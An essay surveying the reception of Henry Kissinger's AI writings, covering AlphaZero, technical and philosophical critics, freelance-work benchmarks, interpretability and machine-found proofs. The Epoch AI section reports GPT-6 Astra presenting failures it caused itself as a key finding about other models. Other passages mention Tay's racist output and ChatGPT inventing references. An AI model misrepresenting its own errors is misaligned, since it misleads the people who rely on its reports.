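# Reception and criticism of Kissinger's "How the Enlightenment Ends"

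## What Kissinger argued, from the 2018 essay to the later books

The Atlantic published Henry Kissinger's essay on artificial intelligence (AI), *How the Enlightenment Ends*, in its June 2018 issue. Kissinger (1923–2023) was a historian who served as national security adviser and secretary of state under Presidents Richard Nixon and Gerald Ford. The Enlightenment was the eighteenth-century movement that made human reason, used in public, the test of knowledge and authority. Kissinger argued that AI may end it by producing results that people rely on but cannot explain. He developed this argument in several more essays and two books, all with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and other co-authors. The second book came out a year after Kissinger's death.

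### A talk about Go

Kissinger became interested in AI by accident. He wrote that he was about to skip the AI session at a conference "on transatlantic issues" when the opening of the talk made him stay. He told the story a little differently in 2021, at the Council on Foreign Relations' *Malcolm and Carolyn Wiener Annual Lecture on Science and Technology*, saying that Schmidt, whom he barely knew, stood in the doorway and urged him to go back in.

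Kissinger almost certainly heard the talk at the 2015 Bilderberg conference, a private yearly meeting of politicians, executives and academics. His 2018 essay dates it to "three years ago", though TIME's *Henry Kissinger's Last Crusade*, a 2021 interview, places it at the 2016 conference. DW reported that AI was on the 2015 agenda, and the participant list in Deutsche Wirtschafts Nachrichten's *Liste der Bilderberg-Teilnehmer veröffentlicht* (2015) includes both Kissinger and Demis Hassabis, a founder of the AI company DeepMind. Kissinger also remembered hearing about a program that would soon challenge the champions of the board game Go, and DeepMind's program did that in March 2016. He never named the speaker in the essay, but Hassabis is the obvious candidate.

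In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory. The game is a bounded problem, meaning its rules are fixed and fully stated. It is also very hard for a computer, because the number of possible positions is enormous and, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), no scientist had found good rules of thumb for judging positions. Programmers could not write down what a strong player knows, so they had to train a machine to learn it.

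A neural network is a large mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers. To train it, engineers give it an example, measure how far its output is from the correct one, and adjust the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After a vast number of repetitions, the network performs well, but its skill is stored in those numbers, where nobody can simply read it.

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) described the program AlphaGo in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*. They trained one set of networks to propose moves and another to estimate who was winning, first using games by human experts and then self-play, in which a program improves by playing against itself. AlphaGo beat the European champion 5–0, then Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 in March 2016, and the top-ranked Ke Jie 3–0 in May 2017.

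In Kissinger's account of the talk, the machine started from the rules alone and taught itself everything else. That is wrong for AlphaGo, which began with human games, but it fits the two programs that followed. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) described a version that began with random moves and trained on no human games. After three days of self-play, it won 100 games to 0 against the AlphaGo that had beaten Lee. Two months later, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaZero, which played chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go.

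AlphaZero's training loop is short enough to state. A single network takes in the board position and gives two outputs: a probability for every legal move (p) and a forecast of the game's result (v). The program plays both sides. Before each move it simulates many continuations, guided by the network, and this search yields a better set of move probabilities (π). When the game ends, the rules settle the actual result (z), which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network to reduce the quantity

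(z − v)² − π · log p

together with a small term that keeps the network's numbers from growing too large. The first part grows when the forecast was wrong. The second grows when the network's move preferences stray from what the search found. The adjusted network plays the next games, and the cycle repeats.

After four hours of training, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program that human experts had tuned over years. In a 100-game match, the fully trained version won 28, drew 72 and lost none, while examining about 80,000 positions a second compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Silver and colleagues also reported, though Kissinger did not mention it, that during self-play AlphaZero independently discovered the twelve openings human players use most. Kissinger's description of a style "not previously seen in chess history" is fair to much of its play, but AlphaZero also rediscovered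 much that people already knew.

### The 2018 argument

In the essay, Kissinger credited the printing press with letting the search for empirical knowledge displace religious doctrine. People learned to test inherited beliefs by their own analysis, and the present world order grew out of that habit. He thought the internet had already weakened the habit, because users look up what they need at the moment and seldom ask about context or history. Search engines tailor answers to each user, so that "truth becomes relative". Politicians, under constant pressure from small aggrieved groups, lose the time to reflect.

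Kissinger argued that AI goes much further than older automation, which reaches a goal by steps that people laid down. A self-trained machine finds its own steps, and in Go and chess these led to better play than any human's. Its algorithms are mathematical interpretations of data, he wrote, and "do not explain the underlying reality that produces them". He expected people to use the results anyway, either by imitating the machine's procedure as though it were thought or by simply accepting its output. In both cases, he believed, they risk losing the capacity he called the essence of human cognition. The eventual result would be a society that can no longer interpret its world in terms that mean anything to it, which Kissinger compared to the Incas facing a Spanish culture they could not comprehend.

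These steps do not have equal support. AlphaGo and AlphaZero are real evidence that a machine can reach better results by unfamiliar routes. Kissinger had only his remarks on the internet to support the next step, that people will accept such results and then lose the ability to explain things for themselves. He also left another outcome open when he asked whether Go players could learn AlphaGo's strange moves now that "a new master" had shown them. The title is much more certain than the text, in which Kissinger concludes by asking what becomes of human consciousness if AI surpasses its explanatory power.

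One of Kissinger's three worries was that AI may produce results nobody intended. His example was Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016 to make friendly conversation in the manner of a 19-year-old girl. It soon began producing racist and sexist messages. Kissinger acknowledged that some in the industry blamed a badly run experiment, but he thought the episode exposed a deeper difficulty, because people do not agree on what counts as offensive and so can hardly give a machine the context behind its instructions. He asked whether small deviations like these might accumulate into catastrophic ones.

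He also feared that AI could change human thinking and values even when it worked exactly as its makers intended. Go players had traditionally wanted more than victory from the game, including lessons they could apply elsewhere in life. AlphaGo was built only to win, and he argued that by winning in its own way it changed the purpose of the game. He extended the concern to children, who might learn their values from conversation with "untethered algorithms". He doubted that programmers could fix the problem by requiring AI to be ethical, since whole academic disciplines exist because people cannot agree on what "ethical" means.

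Kissinger's thesis depends on his last worry, that AI may reach the intended goal but be unable to explain its reasons in terms a person can follow, a difficulty usually called opacity. He illustrated it with a thought experiment about a driverless car that must choose between killing a grandparent and killing a child. He imagined that the car, if asked to justify its choice, could truthfully give only two answers. It could say that it did not know, because it followed mathematical principles and not human ones, or that the questioner would not understand, because it had been trained to act and not to explain. Kissinger expected driverless cars to be common within a decade.

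The essay is more restrained than its title may suggest. Kissinger treated the idea of machines turning on their creators as science fiction and thought they were more likely to misread human instructions. He expected "extraordinary benefits" in medicine and clean energy. He described what the machines do as "unprecedented memorization and computation" rather than thought, and wrote that the term artificial intelligence may be a misnomer. He acknowledged his "lack of technical competence", which he had tried to make up for by organizing informal discussions with acquaintances in technology and the humanities.

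Kissinger's remedies were modest given the scale of his worry. He wanted AI developers, whom he called as inexperienced in politics and philosophy as he was in technology, to ask themselves the questions he had raised and build the answers into their engineering. He also proposed a US presidential commission of leading thinkers to help the country form a vision for AI, but he didn't specify what powers it would have or what decisions it would make. This is at least consistent with his view that the age had produced a dominating technology "in search of a guiding philosophy", which implies that ideas were needed before rules.

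### What the later versions changed

By 2018 the discussions had become regular. Kissinger told TIME that Schmidt had set up seminars of four or five people every three or four weeks. They eventually brought in Daniel Huttenlocher, a computer scientist who became dean of the computing college at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The three men then met every Sunday afternoon for a year.

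*The Metamorphosis* (Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher, 2019) was the trio's first joint essay, also published in The Atlantic. It kept AlphaZero as the lead example, but much of it concerned international security, the field in which Kissinger had spent his career. The essay argued that nuclear deterrence and arms control require each side to know roughly what the other has. A country that uses AI to develop weapons and tactics in simulation has an incentive to keep them secret, because disclosing the details in negotiations would give up the advantage of its rivals' ignorance. Fear of the unknown may then tempt states to strike first. The essay's other new theme was companionship. It suggested that digital assistants might become the main source of conversation and knowledge for many children, and a comfort to lonely old people.

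In 2018 Kissinger wrote that AI "establishes its own objectives". That claim is hard to reconcile with AlphaZero, whose designers set its objective when they chose to score wins, draws and losses. The later Atlantic article, which he wrote with two technologists, dropped the claim and described AI as having no "independently developed intent or goals". The three also discussed more concrete remedies: programming digital assistants to refuse philosophical questions, requiring a human in high-stakes work such as reading X-rays, auditing AI systems against human values, and founding a field of AI ethics on the model of bioethics. The presidential commission was not among them. They also called the AI revolution "unstoppable", a word that critics later took up.

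The first book, *The Age of AI* (2021), extended the thesis from board games to science. Its most useful new example is halicin, an antibiotic that MIT researchers found with the help of AI. Schmidt explained at the Council on Foreign Relations that the scientists wanted to search 100 million compounds, so they built one network to generate candidates and another to grade them by how far they differed from existing antibiotics. Kissinger interrupted to add, "But they didn't know why." Halicin supports his thesis better than Go does, because the rules of Go are a human invention, while a molecule's effect on bacteria is a fact of nature of the kind Enlightenment science set out to explain.

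Kissinger and his co-authors were more hopeful in the book than he had been alone, writing of the future that "humans still control it". Their accompanying Wall Street Journal essay, *The Challenge of Being Human in the Age of AI*, argued that AI would "challenge the primacy of human reason" and renewed the proposal for a commission. According to MIT News, the government would administer the commission and thinkers from many fields would staff it. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Kissinger also asked companies to study the wider implications of what their AI systems discover, and the United States and China to begin talks on restraint.

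OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public in November 2022. Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher responded in February 2023 with an essay in The Wall Street Journal. *ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution* contains the sharpest statement of their thesis, arguing that such AI "furthers human knowledge but not human understanding". In their account, Enlightenment knowledge grew in steps that others could test and teach, whereas ChatGPT gives fluent answers at once, without sources, by a process its makers cannot fully describe.

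This essay also fixed the weak step in the 2018 argument by explaining why people would accept results they could not follow. The three pointed to automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too readily, and expected it to be especially strong when the output is authoritative prose. They added that skills such as critical thinking and writing may atrophy when people stop using them. They proposed training people to question the computer's output, and relied more on strong cultural norms than on law.

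But ChatGPT, the new example, posed a different problem from AlphaZero, which was right for reasons nobody could follow. ChatGPT could be plainly wrong and still persuade, which is an older danger. When the three asked it for six references on Kissinger's views about technology, it gave one real title, with the wrong date, and invented the other five. Readers can catch a false reference by looking it up, but they have no such easy way to check a correct result that nobody can explain. The 2023 essay treats these two problems as one.

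The last book, *Genesis* (Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt, 2024), appeared in November 2024. Craig Mundie, a former head of research and strategy at Microsoft, replaced Huttenlocher as co-author, and the historian Niall Ferguson wrote the foreword. The book covers far more than the 2018 essay, with chapters on politics, security, prosperity and science. Kirkus Reviews' review of *Genesis* notes that much of the book concerns AI in government, where leaders might have to choose between their own judgment and that of a machine that is always correct. It also mentions a long section on how people would live if they no longer had to work. The original thesis survives in the book's warning, quoted in Publishers Weekly's review, that AI nobody understands could bring back "a premodern acceptance of unexplained authority".

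## The charge that Kissinger misunderstood the technology

The most common technical objection to Kissinger's essay is that he drew conclusions about AI in general from its success at board games. Timothy Carone made this objection in *Why Henry Kissinger--or Anyone Else--Shouldn't Fear AI*, published in Scientific American in July 2018. He called the mistake a "conflation error", in which people see a program beat chess champions and expect similar success in managing a supply chain or settling insurance claims, although those tasks have little in common with chess.

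### Chess with changing rules

The rules of chess never change, so a century-old book on the game is still useful. Carone asked readers to imagine a version whose rules vary. Chicago uses one set on Tuesdays and Moscow another on Thursdays, Mexico uses a new board every month, and a player in Sweden may decide what a piece does after the game has begun. This is an unbounded problem, because nobody could write down a single set of rules for the game. Carone thought insurance claims and supply chains were similar, because regulations, demand and technology keep changing. Developers can only train an AI on large amounts of data about such work and hope it succeeds, and they may need a year or more to find out whether it does.

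The objection is stronger than it may look, because AlphaZero needs fixed rules both to play against itself and to determine who won. An insurer cannot simulate next year's claims exactly, and it has no fixed rule for judging whether it settled a claim well. In Mind Matters' *Henry Kissinger on Why We Must Adapt to AI* (2019), the computer analyst Jonathan Bartlett made a similar point about the 2019 Atlantic article, writing that AlphaZero is worthless if it "can't simulate the game 100%".

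Kissinger did make the leap that Carone described. After recounting AlphaZero's few hours of self-play, he asked where AI would be in five years and what would happen to human cognition in general, but he gave no argument connecting chess to anything else. He had noticed the difference between a game and the world, though. He chose the driverless car as another example because driving involves situations "impossible to anticipate and hence to program in advance", which is nearly Carone's definition of an unbounded problem. Kissinger concluded that such machines have to learn for themselves, while Carone concluded that nobody can know in advance how well they will do it.

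Carone misread the essay as treating AI as "probably an existential problem" and grouped Kissinger with Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. The text barely supports this, since Kissinger set aside the idea of a machine revolt. He came closest to Carone's reading when he asked about small deviations growing into catastrophe and feared that AI could diminish "the human condition itself", but the second remark is about people losing their competence, not about extinction. Carone did concede to Kissinger that it is very difficult to ask an AI why it made a decision. He cited a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, after which the self-driving car could supply data about its operations but no explanation.

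### Calculators and hype

In October 2018 the blogger Greg Fish went further than Carone in *henry kissinger’s misplaced warnings about artificial intelligence*, published on World of Weird Things. He compared the essay to a padded term paper and described neural networks as "fancy calculators" that apply statistical formulas to well-defined tasks. Nobody expects to be replaced by a calculator, he argued, even though it can multiply four-digit numbers in milliseconds. Fish held that neural networks are no step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as a machine that is both intelligent and conscious. He likened neural networks to rocket engines, which engineers know how to build and improve, and AGI to warp drives, which may be impossible.

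This is an odd reply to Kissinger, who also denied that the machines think. His essay mentions general intelligence only once, as something researchers are trying to build, and he used the term to mean only an AI that can carry out tasks in several fields.

Fish had a better argument against the fear that people will stop thinking for themselves. Doctors who worked with IBM's cancer-treatment system tested it rigorously and pointed out its many flaws rather than trusting its advice. This is evidence that experts can resist a machine's advice, and Kissinger offered none to the contrary, though a system with many flaws is easy for experts to resist.

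Other critics thought Kissinger and his co-authors had believed the industry's advertising. The Federalist's *Save The Artificial Intelligence Party For When It Actually Becomes Intelligent*, a reply to the 2019 article, complained that developers had offered "absolutely no proof" that AI would ever succeed on a large scale outside controlled settings. It cited Uber's self-driving cars, which still needed two safety specialists at the controls, and social media companies that boasted of their algorithms while hiring thousands of people in Manila to check content. It also called AlphaZero's chess victory "essentially a hoax", because Google had given its program a much more powerful processor than its opponent's and had limited moves to one minute. Those conditions may have widened the margin, but they do not explain how a program that had studied no human games came to play at that level,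 which was what had impressed Kissinger.

The broadest version of the complaint appeared in December 2021, after Kissinger and Schmidt spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations. In The Nation's *Intelligence, Artificial and Otherwise*, a journalist who had followed AI for a couple of decades wrote that a handful of successes always seem to promise a vast payoff that "never quite arrives". The article cited a CNN reporter who had recently let a Tesla drive along Atlantic Avenue in Brooklyn and had to intervene to keep it from hitting an oncoming UPS truck. It also cited a credible Guardian article "written" by GPT-3, a language model released by OpenAI in 2020, which editors had assembled from the best parts of eight attempts. GPT-3's answers to simple questions, it added, were often silly, wrong or racist.

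In *‘The Age of AI and Our Human Future’ Review*, Mills attributed the hyperbole in the 2021 book to an assumption that AGI was imminent. He credited the book with acknowledging that AI is narrow, so that a program that can drive a car cannot read a pathology slide, but he thought it missed the significance of this. He called narrowness "a feature, not a bug", because hundreds of start-ups were building useful products by keeping to one task.

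Eric Holloway, a computer engineer whom Mind Matters also quoted, argued that AI faces a limit in principle. A series of 10 two-way decisions has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible outcomes, and a series of 20 has more than a million. Doubling computing power therefore lets a machine look only one decision further ahead, and Holloway concluded that "peak AI is inevitable". His arithmetic is right for a program that checks every outcome, but AlphaZero's network narrows the search, which is how it beat Stockfish while examining far fewer positions.

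Several of these critics had a worry close to Kissinger's. The Nation quoted a computer scientist who feared that people would come to believe AI had superhuman powers and hand over reasoning that it cannot do. The Federalist asked why anyone would study or innovate if they expected AI to do their thinking for them. If the critics were right that Kissinger overrated AI, his fear of misplaced trust is more reasonable, because people can defer to an unreliable machine. But it also weakens his claim that the machines would exceed humans' ability to explain them.

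### Kissinger's own technical statements

Kissinger's inexperience with technology shows in his account of how AI works. He wrote that automation deals with means, while AI deals with ends and sets its own objectives. That claim conflicts with the rest of the 2018 essay, where he wrote that AI "knows only one purpose: to win" and would probably win any game "assigned to it". The 2019 article dropped the claim that AI sets its own objectives.

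AlphaZero worked out for itself how to reach the goal of winning. Nobody told it how much a bishop is worth or when to give one up. It learned which positions tend to lead to victory. If Kissinger meant that AI can set its own intermediate aims, he was right, and this is a departure from older automation. In his own distinction between means and ends, however, those aims are means. Correcting him on who sets the final goal does little to weaken his thesis, which requires only that a machine reach a human goal by a route people cannot follow.

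He also described AI systems as "in constant flux", because they take in new data as they operate and then try to improve themselves. This confuses training with use. AlphaZero's numbers changed during training but were fixed by the time it played the match. Today's chatbots work in much the same way, and a conversation with one does not alter the underlying network. This gives people some control, because they can test a finished system before they release it. Some systems do keep learning from their users, including many that choose which posts or advertisements to show. Kissinger's description also fits AI products over a longer period. Anthropic went from Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 between July and November 2026, so anyone who had learned how one version behaved soon had to learn how another did, although the company decided when to make each change.

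Kissinger's phrase "unprecedented memorization and computation" is half right. A neural network does compute, but memorization cannot account for AlphaZero's play. Chess has far too many positions to store, and most games soon reach one that has never occurred before, so the program must apply what it has learned to new positions. Bartlett made the same mistake when he described AlphaZero as memorizing the likeliest move from "a bazillion played moves". Kissinger and his co-authors were more accurate in their 2023 essay for The Wall Street Journal, where they wrote that ChatGPT's answers are "generated anew" and not simply copied from text in its memory. Kissinger's statement in the 2018 essay that AI learns by "marginal adjustments to its algorithms" is a fair lay description of training, although the adjustments are to the network's numbers.

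### Paid work in 2026

When Carone wrote, nobody had a good way to measure how AI performed on work without fixed rules. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues built one in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), using 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps by itself, receives the same brief and files as the freelancer. No automatic scoring system can yet judge such varied work, so three human evaluators decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equal to the professional's.

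In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Some failures were crude, such as corrupt or empty files and 8-second videos when the client had asked for 8 minutes. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 464* that the top score had risen to 16.1% by July 2026. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* identifies the model as Claude Fable 5 and gives 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

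The top score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months, which makes it hard to keep saying that the payoff never arrives. Fish's comparison with rockets and warp drives and Mills's confidence in AI's narrowness have also held up poorly. Fable 5.2 is a general-purpose neural network, and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's report that it can control physical robots on tasks it was not explicitly trained for. On a test with a simulated two-armed robot, it did better than most AI systems built for that purpose. None of this shows that a machine could be conscious, which was part of Fish's definition of AGI, but Kissinger's thesis does not require machines to be conscious.

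Carone's distinction has held up better. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the projects in the index are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that AI could take over a whole profession. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that involves dealing with clients or being part of a team, so the index does not test whether AI can cope when a client changes the brief halfway through, as players change the game in Carone's Swedish chess.

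The research group Epoch AI tested models on work closer to an ordinary office job, using tasks its own staff do, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two best models met 65% of the requirements for a human employee, but counted this as failure because Epoch would have rejected each piece of work or sent it back for revision. The models were better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than at open-ended ones that called for judgment. In one pilot experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set the text limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including Fable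 5.2, met the employee standard on any task.

This is what one would expect from Carone's distinction, although the limits of what AI can do are changing. Hong and colleagues had to drop basic chart-making from their tests because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Carone was right in his limited claim that success in games does "not necessarily" carry over to unbounded work. He also came closer than Kissinger to describing how AI would advance. AlphaZero used no human data, whereas today's general-purpose models start by learning from vast amounts of human writing, much as Carone said an AI for unbounded work would have to. Kissinger was right that AI would spread far beyond games, but AlphaZero was little evidence for it.

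### Driverless cars

Kissinger's most easily checked forecast was that driverless cars were "likely to be prevalent on roads within a decade", or by mid-2028. His critics disagreed with each other about this. Carone wrote in 2018 that some self-driving cars were already "far better than most human drivers", in a paragraph that also discussed the Tempe crash. The Nation argued that the software had evidently made little progress in the three years after that crash.

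The Nation's main evidence was a Tesla whose driver had to be ready to take over. Waymo, a sister company of Google, had already opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, more than a year before the article appeared. By 2025 it was running such services in several US cities, but its fleet had only a few thousand cars in a country with well over 200 million registered vehicles. Driverless cars would have to multiply very quickly to be "prevalent" by 2028.

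Mistakes also do much more harm in driving than in freelance work. An agent that succeeds on 41% of projects may already be useful, because a client can reject a bad floor plan and lose little. But a car that makes a serious mistake even once in a thousand trips is too dangerous to use.

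## Whether machines that cannot explain themselves would end the Enlightenment

Even if AI becomes as capable as Kissinger expected, his thesis depends on two further claims: that people will be unable to explain its results, and that relying on unexplained results would end the Enlightenment. Researchers have gathered a good deal of evidence on the first claim since 2018, but the second depends more on how one defines the Enlightenment.

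### What the Enlightenment was

The philosopher Yuk Hui (2019), in *What Begins After the End of the Enlightenment?*, objected that Kissinger had described only half of the Enlightenment. It promoted reason, but it was also a political movement, and European powers used ships and weapons to spread its values around the world. Kissinger had written that technology spread Enlightenment philosophy. Hui argued that technology has since taken philosophy's place, because countries now measure their progress by technology. He concluded that the rapid advance of technology, including AI, is "not a rupture, but the continuation of the Enlightenment".

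Hui thought modern technology had created a problem by putting every society on a single timeline, on which it counts as ahead or behind according to how far it has followed Europe. Any country that slows down in AI then risks falling behind. He proposed changing direction, which in physics is also a form of acceleration. Different cultures would develop technology from their own ideas about the place of humans in the world, which he called technodiversity. He also traced Kissinger's gloom to Oswald Spengler, the German writer who held that civilizations grow and decay like organisms. Kissinger had written his Harvard honors thesis partly on Spengler.

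Hui's argument is a good correction to Kissinger's history, but it mostly doesn't address his worry about machines that cannot explain themselves. If any technology that spreads everywhere continues the Enlightenment, then AI continues it even if nobody can explain anything AI produces. Hui also did not describe what a differently conceived AI would be like, and he admitted that the work "remains to be thought". Chinese and American companies now train the same kind of neural network, which supports his point about the single timeline, but the Chinese networks are no easier to explain.

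Immanuel Kant's definition of enlightenment bears more directly on Kissinger's argument. In his 1784 essay "What is Enlightenment?", Kant defined it as people's emergence from self-imposed immaturity, by which he meant relying on others to think for them. His examples were people who let a book understand for them, a pastor act as their conscience or a doctor decide their diet. The motto of the Enlightenment, he wrote, was "Have the courage to use your own understanding".

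Marc Rotenberg used this definition to criticize *The Age of AI* in *Artificial Intelligence and Galileo's Telescope* (2021), published in Issues in Science and Technology. Kissinger and his co-authors had drawn on a different work by Kant, the *Critique of Pure Reason*, which concerns the limits of human knowledge. They suggested that it could prepare readers for machines that know a reality people cannot perceive. Rotenberg replied that Kant also distrusted guardians who judge on other people's behalf, and would hardly have welcomed "a world dominated by opaque and unaccountable machines". He wrote that Galileo's telescope had challenged the authorities of its day, whereas an "AI priesthood" now expects people to accept its machines' predictions without question.

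On Kant's definition, only people can end the Enlightenment, by letting a machine judge for them when they could have judged for themselves. Kissinger might have agreed, since he feared that people would do this. But Kant blamed people for lacking courage, and courage doesn't help with a result that no human could follow. Whether Kant's definition applies to AI therefore depends on whether its results must stay unexplained.

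Roger Berkowitz, who directs the Hannah Arendt Center at Bard College, seemed to think machines that cannot explain themselves must end the Enlightenment. In *The New Human-Machine World* (2023), a short and largely approving response to the 2023 essay on ChatGPT, he wrote that knowledge was again becoming "something humanly unknowable". Such knowledge had once belonged to God, he argued, and would now belong to an inhuman intelligence. People would have to find ways of responding to policies they could not understand, unless they merged their brains with computers. Berkowitz offered no evidence that this knowledge has to be out of reach, and some of the best evidence, which comes from the games that first alarmed Kissinger, suggests that it does not.

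### What players learned from the machines

Kissinger had himself asked whether people could learn AlphaGo's unfamiliar moves. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, looked for an answer in more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. For each one they had KataGo, a program stronger than any human, choose its own best move and estimate the chance of winning after each of the two. They scored the player's move as

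100 − (winning chance after the program's move − winning chance after the player's move)

with both chances in percent. A player whose move leaves a 52% chance of winning, when the program's move would have left 55%, scores 97.

The scores hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 and other superhuman programs came out in 2017. Players also began to leave familiar sequences of moves earlier in the game. Before AlphaGo, the move that first departed from all recorded games was on average about 0.6 points worse than other moves, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, these new moves improved by about 1.1 points and other moves by 0.6, so the gap nearly closed.

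Shin and colleagues found evidence that memorizing the program's choices, which would be close to the blind imitation Kissinger feared, did not fully explain the players' improvement. The improvement remained when the researchers excluded the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's. It also appeared in moves 21 to 50, though by move 21 almost every game has reached a position that nobody has seen before and that players could not have memorized. Players also responded better just after an opponent had departed from the program's preferred line.

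Memorization therefore cannot account for all of the gain. Shin and colleagues did not establish that AI caused the gain by encouraging players to experiment, and they examined only the first 60 moves of each game. Nor does the gain prove that players can explain why their moves are better. Still, professional players are far from having stopped thinking. Lee said that AlphaGo "made me realize that I must study Go more".

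Go players mostly had to learn from the programs' moves and evaluations. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked inside the chess network itself for ideas that people did not have. They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal numbers, which they wrote as a vector v. To find one, they compared a line of play that AlphaZero preferred with a worse line it had considered, and required that

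v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each step, where z⁺ is the network's internal state along the preferred line and z⁻ its state along the worse one. In other words, the concept had to be at least as present in the good plan as in the bad one. They favored vectors that draw on few of the network's numbers, so as to leave out irrelevant information.

The researchers next trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on examples of each candidate concept to see whether it learned anything useful, and discarded the 97.6% that failed this test. Of the rest, they kept only those that AlphaZero's games captured better than human games did.

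Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to solve puzzles based on the surviving concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions, with no explanation in words, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Their combined score rose from 13 out of 52 to 24 out of 51. One player improved from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12, while another went only from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Of the 13 concepts, the players did better on eight, the same on three and worse on two.

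One puzzle shows what there was to learn from AlphaZero. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero moved it two squares further, provoked Black into pushing a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance exposes Black's king, so this apparently wasteful detour lets White sacrifice the queen a few moves later for a long-term advantage. Without the pawn's advance, the sacrifice would lose.

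Schut and colleagues called the experiment a proof of concept. It had only four players, and the puzzles varied in difficulty. Seeing AlphaZero's solutions may also have primed the players to look for strange moves in general. The researchers could explain the bishop's detour in plain language, but they found it hard to say exactly what it shared with the other puzzles for the same concept. The players seem to have learned something from the machine that neither they nor the researchers could fully put into words.

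### What interpretability can explain

The chess experiment belongs to interpretability, the research that tries to explain an AI model's behavior from its internal workings. Its results are mixed. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many human chess concepts inside the network, although it was never trained on human games. This counts against the idea that a self-taught machine must think in wholly foreign terms. But *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) found that the resemblance fades in the deeper layers of another network, which plays at grandmaster level. The early layers encoded concepts such as control of the center with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in the deeper layers, which are responsible for the network's strongest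 play.

Researchers can detect familiar concepts in a network and sometimes extract an unfamiliar one and teach it by example. They cannot yet fully explain why a large model produced a particular answer. In *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, the mathematician Alexander Gamburd (2026) quotes a September 2026 essay in which OpenAI's chief scientist wrote of AI that "its overall action evades a description we can fully understand". Unlike the driverless car in Kissinger's thought experiment, a chatbot will explain its answer if asked. But the explanation is also generated text, and it may not match the computation behind the answer. Kissinger was right about opacity in this sense, and even Carone, his critic in Scientific American, had conceded that AI decisions are hard to interrogate.

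### Proofs without readers

Gamburd thinks mathematics is the best place to test Kissinger's thesis, because there "knowledge without understanding" has an exact meaning. A computer can certify that a theorem is true even if no person knows why. His main example is a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A famous million-dollar prize problem is whether a smooth flow can break down in a finite time. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that it can, in the version of the problem where a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

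About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. A second model then spent 17 hours translating it into about 616,000 lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The written version is 166 pages long, and as of September 20, Gamburd knew of nobody who had read all of it.

Gamburd argues that OpenAI's proof matters well beyond mathematics. Enlightenment thinkers admired geometry because it showed that people could know something for certain without trusting an authority. Anyone with enough patience could trace Euclid's proofs back to the axioms. For three centuries, with a few disputed exceptions, a theorem became certain only when a person had understood it, and Gamburd believes OpenAI's proof ended that.

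Gamburd does not object to computers as such. When Appel and Haken proved in 1976 that four colors are enough for any map, their computer checked nearly two thousand cases, but people had devised the strategy and could explain it. He expects machines to produce proofs too long and tangled for anyone to follow in a lifetime, because their training rewards any proof that passes the checker, legible or not. Mathematicians who accepted such a proof would be taking it on authority, much as medieval Christians took articles of faith. Like Rotenberg, Gamburd thinks people still have a choice, so he wants mathematicians to withhold acceptance until a human being understands the proof and can explain it to someone else.

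Mathematicians already rely on theorems they have not checked. Gamburd answers that this is like accepting a promissory note, because the proof exists in a form that a trained person could read. One of his footnotes describes a case that is harder to fit into his history. In 2016 three researchers settled a problem about triangles with whole-number sides using a proof of almost 200 terabytes, which a program verified and no person read. Mathematicians could therefore be certain of a result without understanding its proof a decade before OpenAI's announcement, though the problem was far less famous.

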